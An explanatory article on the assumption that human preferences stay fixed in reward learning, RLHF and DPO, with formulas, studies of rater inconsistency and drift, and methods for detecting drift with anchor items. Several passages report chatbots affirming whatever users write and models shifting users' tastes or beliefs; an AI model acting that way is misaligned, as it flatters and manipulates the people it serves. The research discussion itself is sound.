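# The stationary-preference assumption in reward learning and preference data

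## What does it mean to treat human preferences as fixed?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that develops methods for estimating what people want from what they do or choose. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down as a scoring rule, as they can for chess, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious scoring rule. A reward-learning method estimates the rule from evidence, such as a recording of a person doing the task or judgments about which of two attempts was better. Engineers then train a system to score well under the estimated rule. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have relied on this approach since 2022.

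Most of these methods assume that people's preferences don't change over time. Preferences are *stationary* if the probability that a person chooses one option over another is the same whenever they are asked. Stationary preferences can be noisy. A person who picks the shorter of two answers 69 times in 100 has stationary preferences if the rate is still the same next spring. Stationary preferences can also depend on circumstances. Someone who likes coffee at eight and tea at four has stationary preferences as long as the data include the hour, because the hour is then part of the question. The assumption excludes only changes that the recorded question doesn't account for.

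### Rewards inferred from behaviour

A *reward function* assigns each outcome or response a number for how much a person wants it. It is usually part of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone acting step by step. The model has states, actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. It concentrates on the stationary version of the model, which it describes as dominant in both fields. In that version the reward function does not change over time, so it is written $r(s,a)$ rather than $r(s,a,t)$.

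Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They hoped to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

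Drivers do not always take their best route, so most researchers now allow for mistakes. The standard device is the *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who picks better actions more often than worse ones but not always. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, write the probability of an action as

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

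Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward, under reward function $R$, that the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how random the person's choices are. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the choice is almost random. If two routes home are worth 2 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the driver takes the better one 73 per cent of the time.

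To learn $R$ from a whole recording, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate actions:

$$P(\text{recording} \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Ho and colleagues state that this step requires the person's policy, the rule that links states to action probabilities, to be stationary and to depend only on the present state. In the formula, the index $t$ counts steps and appears on the states and actions but not on $R$, so the reward function is the same at every step. If $R_t$ replaced $R$, the person could have a different reward function at every step, and the observer would have only one action from which to estimate each one.

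A fixed policy is a stronger demand than a fixed reward function. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that people who know exactly what they want still change their behaviour while they learn the task. They simulated such a learner in a small grid world with 25 candidate reward functions, so that a blind guess gives the true one a probability of 4 per cent. An observer that modelled the learner as stationary had barely moved above 4 per cent after watching 181 attempts. The learner was a simple algorithm, and the size of the failure may not carry over to people. The timing of the errors is more instructive: inference was worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner settled down. Giles and Chan take this as a justification for the common practice of letting demonstrators rehearse before anyone starts recording.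 (Even a perfectly steady demonstrator leaves the reward partly open, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell already stressed.)

### From comparisons to a reward model

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. Each recorded judgment is a *preference label*. A *reward model* is a network trained to estimate the reward function from preference labels.

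To get from labels to numbers, nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in reward. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $r^*$ be the true reward function, which nobody observes, and write $r^*_1$ and $r^*_2$ for the rewards it gives the two responses. The chance that a labeller prefers the first is then

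$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*_1}}{e^{r^*_1} + e^{r^*_2}} = \sigma(r^*_1 - r^*_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and the noise parameter set to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds that one beats the other.

Training then consists of adjusting the network's weights $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

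$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,w_i) - r_\phi(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

where the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds $N$ labels, $w_i$ is the response that the labeller preferred in comparison $i$, and $l_i$ is the other one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduce this loss for "a static dataset of comparisons" drawn from $p^*$. There is one $p^*$ for the whole dataset.

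Suppose a prompt asks how to descale a kettle, $y_1$ is a three-sentence answer, $y_2$ is a page with headings, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks the short answer is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The loss on her label is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if she picks the short answer and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if she picks the long one. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference is one minus the predicted probability of her actual choice, which is 0.31 for the short answer and 0.69 for the long one. A label that contradicts the current estimate therefore has more than twice the effect here of one that agrees with it, whether the label is a day old or three years old.

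Suppose the same labeller picked the short answer in March 2025 and the long one in March 2026 because she had changed her mind. The dataset then has two entries with the same prompt and responses but opposite winners. If the reward depended on the date, it could have one gap for 2025 and another for 2026, and both labels could be likely. Without a date there is only one gap $d$, and since $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$ add up to 1, the two labels cannot both have a probability above one half.

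Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, write the missing index in:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

Their dataset therefore has a fourth field, the time at which somebody expressed the preference. They observe that in the ordinary three-field dataset, changes in preference show up as label noise. These changes are easy to miss because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for noise. Christiano and colleagues also added a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random, which would lower the 0.69 in the kettle example to 0.67. That chance stays the same from the first label to the last.

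Christiano and colleagues use the word "non-stationary" to describe their *estimate* of the reward, which kept changing as comparisons came in, so they chose training algorithms that could cope with those changes. They treated the person's own reward function as fixed, and fitted each new estimate to every comparison collected so far. Their labellers worked for between thirty minutes and five hours in total, on tasks described in one or two sentences. Assuming fixed preferences was reasonable for an afternoon of watching a simulated robot. Later work on chatbots kept the formula and applied it to much longer periods and far less definite questions.

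### From the reward model to the chatbot

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, means fitting a reward model to preference labels and training a model to score well on it. In the classic recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then collect comparisons of its responses and fit $r_\phi$. Finally they train the language model, now written $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

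$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

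This objective omits both the times $t_i$ when the labels behind $r_\phi$ were collected and the later time $T$ when people use the finished model. Those users care about the reward at the time of use, $r(x,y,T)$, which is the term Son and colleagues put in their version of the objective. Omitting the $t_i$ assumes that preferences stayed the same while the labels were being collected, and omitting $T$ assumes that they will still be the same when the model is used. If a developer collects every comparison within one week, the first assumption is fairly safe, but the data provide no evidence about the second.

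Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above, in which the best model multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. They then solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains for each response is $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the best one. Putting that into the reward-model loss gives

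$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,w_i) - h_\theta(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the explicit reward $r$, where a time index $t$ could most easily have been added, but it still assumes that preferences are fixed. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to one undated set of comparisons. The index would now have to go on the language model itself, to mark it as the model that best suits people at time $T$. DPO also makes an outdated estimate of preferences harder to isolate. A developer with a separate reward model can refit it to this year's labels and see which scores changed, whereas in DPO the estimate is in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

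### Four claims in one word

All these formulas need is that the probability of a given label stays the same. In practice that rests on four separate claims about the world:

- The person does not change.
- The labelling process does not change: the instructions, the interface, the way of recording an answer.
- The pool of raters does not change.
- The deployed model does not affect the person, the process or the pool.

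Any of them can fail while the others hold. The labeller who came to prefer long answers is an example of *preference drift*, a change over time in what people want. *Label drift* is a broader term for a change over time in the labels that raters give to the same comparison, whatever the cause.

The labelling process can make labels drift even when preferences stay fixed. Giles and Chan mention a labeller who misreads the instructions at first and understands them better after some examples. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the industry buys its labels. Developer and vendor agree on long, detailed instructions, and the labels might then arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams use the first weeks partly for calibration and expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. The rating scale also affects the labels. Some interfaces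 offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others offer an eight-point scale that forces a rater with no preference to pick a winner.

The average label can also shift when the pool of people providing labels changes, even if no individual's preferences do. This can happen suddenly if a vendor moves a contract from one country to another, or if a company starts mixing its users' clicks with the judgments of paid staff. Son and colleagues list the make-up of the audience as a cause of preference drift, along with new information, social influence and cultural trends.

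Drift can also be classified by its cause, independently of the other distinctions. *Exogenous drift* would have happened without the AI system, while *induced drift* is caused by people's exposure to the system or its predecessors. Suppose that 69 per cent of people preferred the short kettle answer in 2024 and 50 per cent do in 2026, but that among comparable people who never used a chatbot the share fell only to 60 per cent. Then nine points of the fall are exogenous and ten are induced, as long as the non-users did not pick up new tastes from friends who use chatbots. The preference labels alone would show the nineteen-point fall, but not how much of it was induced.

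The same difficulty arises in real data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise, and these conversations received more thumbs-up than average. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any particular model. Their possible explanations include a shift in which users send feedback, which would be a change in the pool, and a change in how much users trust AI, which would be a change in the person and might itself be induced. They measured the potential for distortion from transcripts, not whether anyone's wants had changed, so the study makes induced drift plausible but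 does not demonstrate it.

### Why anyone would assume it

Stationarity is mathematically convenient because it makes labels *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Each label is then another draw from the same $p^*$, so more data gives a better estimate. If the true chance of picking the short answer is 0.69, a hundred independent labels estimate it with a standard error of about 0.046, and ten thousand reduce that to 0.0046. A developer can also combine last year's labels with this year's into a *pooled estimate*, a single reward estimate fitted to labels from several periods as if they came from one. If preferences have changed in the meantime, adding labels still shrinks the standard error, but the estimate reflects a blend of old and new preferences.

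A more ambitious justification comes from economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if maximising a single utility function. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says RLHF relies on this result when it reduces preferences to one number, and he objects that essentially none of the conditions hold. The first failure he lists is that preferences "drift during and after labeling". This is a sound criticism of RLHF, though drift does not strictly violate any of the four axioms, which constrain a person's preferences at one moment. Someone could satisfy all of them on Monday and again on Friday with a different utility function each day. So the theorem, even if accepted in full, does not justify combining Monday's labels with Friday's.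 Doing so requires the further assumption that the utility function stayed the same, which usually goes unstated in RLHF.

These formulas describe an older training recipe. Human feedback still plays a central role in post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) in 2026, according to Sharma and colleagues, but it is now used alongside synthetic data generated from written specifications. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) also describes large-scale training on answers that a program can check. Lambert notes that the proportions of preference data from people and from other AI systems are not public for the newest models.

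Reusing old estimates has, if anything, become more common. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, includes a stage called RLHF that uses no new human labels. It takes prompts from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, does not train on the accompanying preference labels, and scores every response with an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model's weights are frozen, so it gives a response the same score in September 2026 as on the day the model was released.

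## Why do preference labels change over time?

People are less consistent than a frozen reward model, even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. They repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better.

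A third of these answers could have changed in three days even if no preferences did. If someone chooses answer A with a fixed probability $p$, and her two choices are independent, they match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.8$ that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The participants may have had the same 80 per cent chance of choosing a particular answer in each pair on both days. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a changed preference. Answers that mostly change in one direction, or that change when something else in the labelling process does, would be better evidence. The possible causes produce different patterns of this kind, and a reward model should follow the changes from only some of them.

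### Wants, information and standards

The simplest cause is that someone's preferences have changed. If the labeller in the kettle example really came to prefer long answers, she should still prefer them next week and when the question is reworded, and she should choose them when nobody is asking her to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for telling genuine preferences from answers people give only because the form requires one. One of these tests needs adjusting here, because it treats giving the same answer at different times as a sign of a genuine preference, and a person who has truly changed her mind would fail it. Her answers would instead be consistent within March 2025 and consistent but different within March 2026. A developer who wants a model to serve people's current preferences should let the reward model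 follow that change.

People can also revise a judgment without changing what they want. Someone who asks for a recipe wants a good dinner, but until she has cooked it she can only judge how it reads. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation right after it ends, and again after they read an email that seems related. In a two-week trial, eight people supplied 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to confidently tell colleagues about a workplace policy, and then one of them explained that the policy no longer applied.

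The statistical evidence is weak. The fall in trust has a p-value of 0.045, and none of the other four reported dimensions got below 0.05. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 23 per cent. The repeated questions also caused some of the revisions. One participant said they had made her more alert to the chatbot's habit of affirming whatever she wrote. The interviews are more convincing than the statistics, because participants could say what they had learned between judgments. Revisions that come from learning something should cluster after people use or check an answer, and should mostly concern things that can turn out to be wrong. The later judgment is usually the one to learn from, because the person is answering the same question with more information, but ordinary RLHF datasets contain the earlier one.

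Standards can rise as well. Someone who gave an answer four stars in 2023 might give it three today because she has seen better ones. If her standard $c_t$ applies equally to every response, it cancels out of a comparison:

$$(r_1 - c_t) - (r_2 - c_t) = r_1 - r_2$$

If a rater's standard rises equally for every quality she judges, her star ratings of an unchanged response will fall, but her choices between two unchanged responses will stay the same. A reward model trained on her comparisons therefore needs no correction, while one trained on several years of her star ratings would overestimate the older responses. If her standard rises faster for accuracy than for friendliness, however, her comparisons can change too, and the shift is hard to distinguish from a change in what she wants.

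*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives a small example of a moving threshold. Two annotators marked examples of antithesis in research papers and labelled some of them annoying. One annotator found 5.6 per cent of the 2026 examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in a second batch on a different day, though the rate was flat within each batch. Because the examples came in random order, the jump affected comparisons between groups of papers less than it affected the overall rate. The cause is unknown, but it could have been mood or knowledge of the results from the first batch, which the researchers had already analysed.

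### The kidney-allocation study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed the same people through several sessions to find out whether the changes were in their answers or in how they decided. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and how much the patient drank before diagnosis. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed every attention check and finished at least three of the five planned sessions, which took up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

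*Response instability* is how often a person departs from her usual answer to a repeated comparison. It averaged between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the comparison. It was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and higher when the facts split two against two or four against four. Keswani and colleagues argue that this is more than random noise, because instability was associated with difficulty, with the number of facts a person relied on and, more weakly, with how long she took. The link with difficulty does not prove this, because a person with fixed Bradley-Terry preferences also answers less consistently when two options are close in reward.

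*Model instability* is a change in the rule that seems to lie behind the answers. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model to the 60 choices, which gives a weight to each fact. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions agreed, corrected for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

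If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance alone would give 50 per cent, the score is 0.6. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, though the correlation is weak (−0.12). Constant noise would not produce this pattern, because it would make Monday's model differ from Tuesday's as much as from next week's.

Response stability and model stability can differ in the same person. Someone who wavers on hard cases but always weighs the facts in roughly the same way has unstable responses and a stable model. Someone who starts to care more about waiting time and less about life years may have an unstable model but still answer the lopsided comparisons as before. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure and found 147 people stable on both, 153 unstable on both, 55 with only unstable responses and 49 with only an unstable model.

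These groups explain why the study finds both simplification and noise. Participants with steady responses relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, giving more weight to the ones they already considered most important. Participants with unstable responses kept using many facts. Those unstable on both measures also reweighted the facts considerably between sessions, and they answered faster than those with only unstable responses. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they were answering partly at random or treating each case on its own. Some of this reweighting may be an artefact, because eight weights estimated from only 60 answers will vary if the answers are random, and the two stability measures have a correlation of 0.65.

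Whether an AI system should follow the simplification depends on why it happened. The early answers are the better guide if participants grew tired and ignored facts they would have considered when fresh, but the later answers are better if participants had worked out what mattered to them. The choices are consistent with both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

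Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, though this pooled model did worse than the individual networks for every group. Random answering would be enough to cause such gaps. In a more direct test of drift, the researchers trained a network on one session and tracked its errors through the later ones. For the participants unstable on both measures, errors rose with distance from the training session in three of four cases. This is fair evidence that their preferences really changed within two weeks, though they were laypeople making hypothetical decisions.

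### Tired, careless and distressed raters

Fatigue can change an annotator's labels within a single working session. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three annotators who labelled text in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became more common for two of the annotators from the fifth batch on, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. A tired preference rater might likewise keep choosing the response on the left. If the interface randomizes which response appears there, her labels move towards an even split, and the reward model underestimates how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

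Most annotators stay alert through a short task. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to around 15 per cent accuracy for a stretch and recovered. Other workers did well on the same images, so the declines were not caused by harder photographs. Mou and colleagues could find these lapses because each photograph had a correct category. Preference labels have no answer key, so a lapse that a reward model should ignore would look like a preference.

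Some labels change because the rater never had much of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, for cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to errors such as careless reading, and only one to a real but unsettled view. They assigned these categories largely by looking at the content, so the proportions are rough.

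Inconsistency can also push the average in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, if a vendor's next batch came from less consistent raters, the average harm score could fall without anyone's view of harm changing.

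Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress could have a similar effect. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading violent or traumatic material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. They have no direct evidence that this has happened in RLHF. Such strain has been documented mainly in content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how often preference raters work under similar conditions.

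Their argument for taking the possibility seriously is mathematical. Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels come from strained raters, whose chance of choosing the validating answer is higher by $\delta$. The average chance is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction. A reward model that fits the 53 to 47 split exactly adds 0.12 to the reward gap. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, this multiplies the odds of the validating answer by $\exp(0.12/\beta)$, or about 3.3 if the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$.

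If the hypothesis is right, labels should drift with time on task and with the recent share of distressing prompts, mostly on emotional subjects and in many raters at once. It would lose support if labels held steady after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Testing this requires records of individual raters, which companies keep private, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan to audit finished models. The audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. Because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tülu 3, the pilot can test the audit method but can't reveal much about strained human raters.

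### New raters, instructions and screens

When the rater pool changes, the labels should shift abruptly on that date, while each continuing rater stays as consistent as before. The shift can be large. In *fine-tuning* work from 2019, cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers and hired labellers chose the best of four texts. Researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, but with the labellers only 38 or 46 per cent, depending on the task. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 per cent. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner, so a new vendor could add or remove many ties but reverse far fewer preferences.

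Whether the reward model should follow a jump like this depends on whose judgment the raters are supposed to supply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developers' judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority of their own. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train a model to follow instructions, fits the first description. Its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If a new vendor's staff label differently under that arrangement, they are making mistakes. But if raters have authority because they represent the public, and the new pool represents it better, the reward model should change to reflect the new labels.

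In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far instructions and screens alter labels on their own by teaching every participant the same reward function. In a simple delivery game, a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of two routes. They could judge a stretch by its *partial return*, the points collected in it, or by its *regret*, how far its moves fall short of the best possible play, and a detour for a coin can make a stretch better on the first measure but worse on the second.

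In one experiment, researchers displayed either the partial return or the regret beside each route in a game, without telling participants to use it. Labels shifted clearly towards the displayed number, compared with a control group that saw neither. Training participants to calculate one of the numbers had the same effect, with ten people in each group. Changing only the question did much less. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels slightly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. These groups had nine people each, and in a later version of the game one wording moved labels significantly towards a criterion the researchers hadn't intended. The evidence is therefore much stronger for displays and training than for wording. The points in a game are also easier to hold fixed than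 a person's views on what makes a helpful answer.

If a change to the interface shifted the labels, a reward model trained on them would learn the effects of the interface. Researchers can record which instructions and interface produced each label, so that a jump on the day of a redesign isn't mistaken for a change of taste. The same caution applies when a chatbot adds speech. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares ratings of the same content as text and as audio, and reports narrower margins between the options in audio. A cut-off for ties that works for text could therefore turn some audio preferences into ties.

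### New comparisons and AI in the labelling

Preference labels sometimes change only because the responses being compared have changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the personalised answer in 48.1 per cent of comparisons when Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, and in 30.7 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. If a developer switched from Claude to Gemini between batches, the preference for personalisation would appear to fall by 17 percentage points. This isn't label drift, and the difference should disappear when people judge the old pairs again. The reward function needs no update, although the reward model may need training on the new kind of response to score it accurately.

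Raters may also get help from AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied 410 crowd workers who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make workers faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. A model graded against the assisted labels scored much higher than it did against unassisted human labels. AI assistance may therefore show up as a shift towards one particular model's answers, and might not show up in response times. A reward model trained on such labels partly learns the assistant's opinion, which is rarely what the developer wants. A rater who uses AI to check a fact and finds that an answer is wrong is a different case, because she has new information.

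Exposure to earlier models could change labels even when raters work without AI help. After two years with a chatbot that answers in headed lists, a person may find plain paragraphs unfinished. If exposure is the cause, the shift should be larger among heavier users and should move towards the habits of the model they used. Heavy users may have differed from the start, so the comparison needs labels from before the exposure or random assignment. If AI systems do change tastes, the case for following the new labels is less straightforward than for other real changes in preference. The person may sincerely prefer the headed list, and ignoring her would mean serving preferences she no longer has. But a developer who always follows such changes rewards a model for having made people like what it already does.

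## How can drift be detected in a preference dataset?

Last year's labels will almost always differ from this year's, because the prompts, the responses and often the raters have changed. To detect drift in preferences, a developer has to hold these fixed. The best way is to repeat old comparisons, but the developer has to plan the repeats in advance. Other methods work on ordinary datasets but hold less fixed, so other changes are more likely to look like drift.

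### Asking the same question again

The most direct method is to have raters judge the same *anchor items* in every period. Each item is a stored prompt with two stored responses. If the share of raters who prefer the first response rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the responses can't be the reason, because they haven't changed.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) checks for drift in scoring by having current scorers re-mark a pool of student answers from a previous assessment. The National Center for Education Statistics then compares the agreement between old and new scores with the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year, which serves as a baseline for ordinary noise. The two figures should be within 8 per cent of each other for answers marked on a two- or three-point scale, and within 10 per cent for scales of four to six points. Preference data needs such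 a baseline even more, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices in three days.

A careless choice of anchors can make stable preferences appear to drift. Suppose raters have a steady 70 per cent chance of preferring the short answer on every pair, and the developer keeps as anchors only the pairs where last year's label favoured the short one. Last year's share is then 100 per cent by construction, and this year's will be about 70. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe the same problem in exam marking, where the method of selecting old answers for rescoring can by itself make scorers look stricter, more lenient or unchanged. Their remedy requires a second label from the first period. The developer takes the pairs whose first label favoured the short answer and compares last year's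 second label with this year's new one. If both favour the short answer 70 per cent of the time, preferences have not drifted. In their simulations, tests built on this comparison raised slightly fewer false alarms than intended and had good power to detect real drift.

Raters should not recognise an anchor, because they may then repeat their earlier answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two responses were, showed some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. It also included pairs of identical responses, and raters gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Identical pairs would be useful in preference data too. If raters increasingly pick the left-hand copy, the cause is inattention or the screen layout, since the responses are the same.

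Annotation teams often already have something similar. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) recommends making at least 5 per cent of work items hidden test questions with known answers, and replacing these questions regularly. Regular replacement makes sense for catching careless raters, but measuring drift would require keeping some of the questions the same for years.

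Even perfect anchors can show only that labels have drifted, not why. Anchors can also become outdated. An answer about tax rates that was correct in 2023 may be wrong in 2026, and raters who mark it down for that reason have the same preferences as before.

### How many labels does it take?

Suppose raters split evenly on one anchor last year, and the developer wants to know whether this year's rate is 60 per cent. With win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of independent labels needed in each period is

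$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, so distinguishing 55 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 1,560 labels per period.

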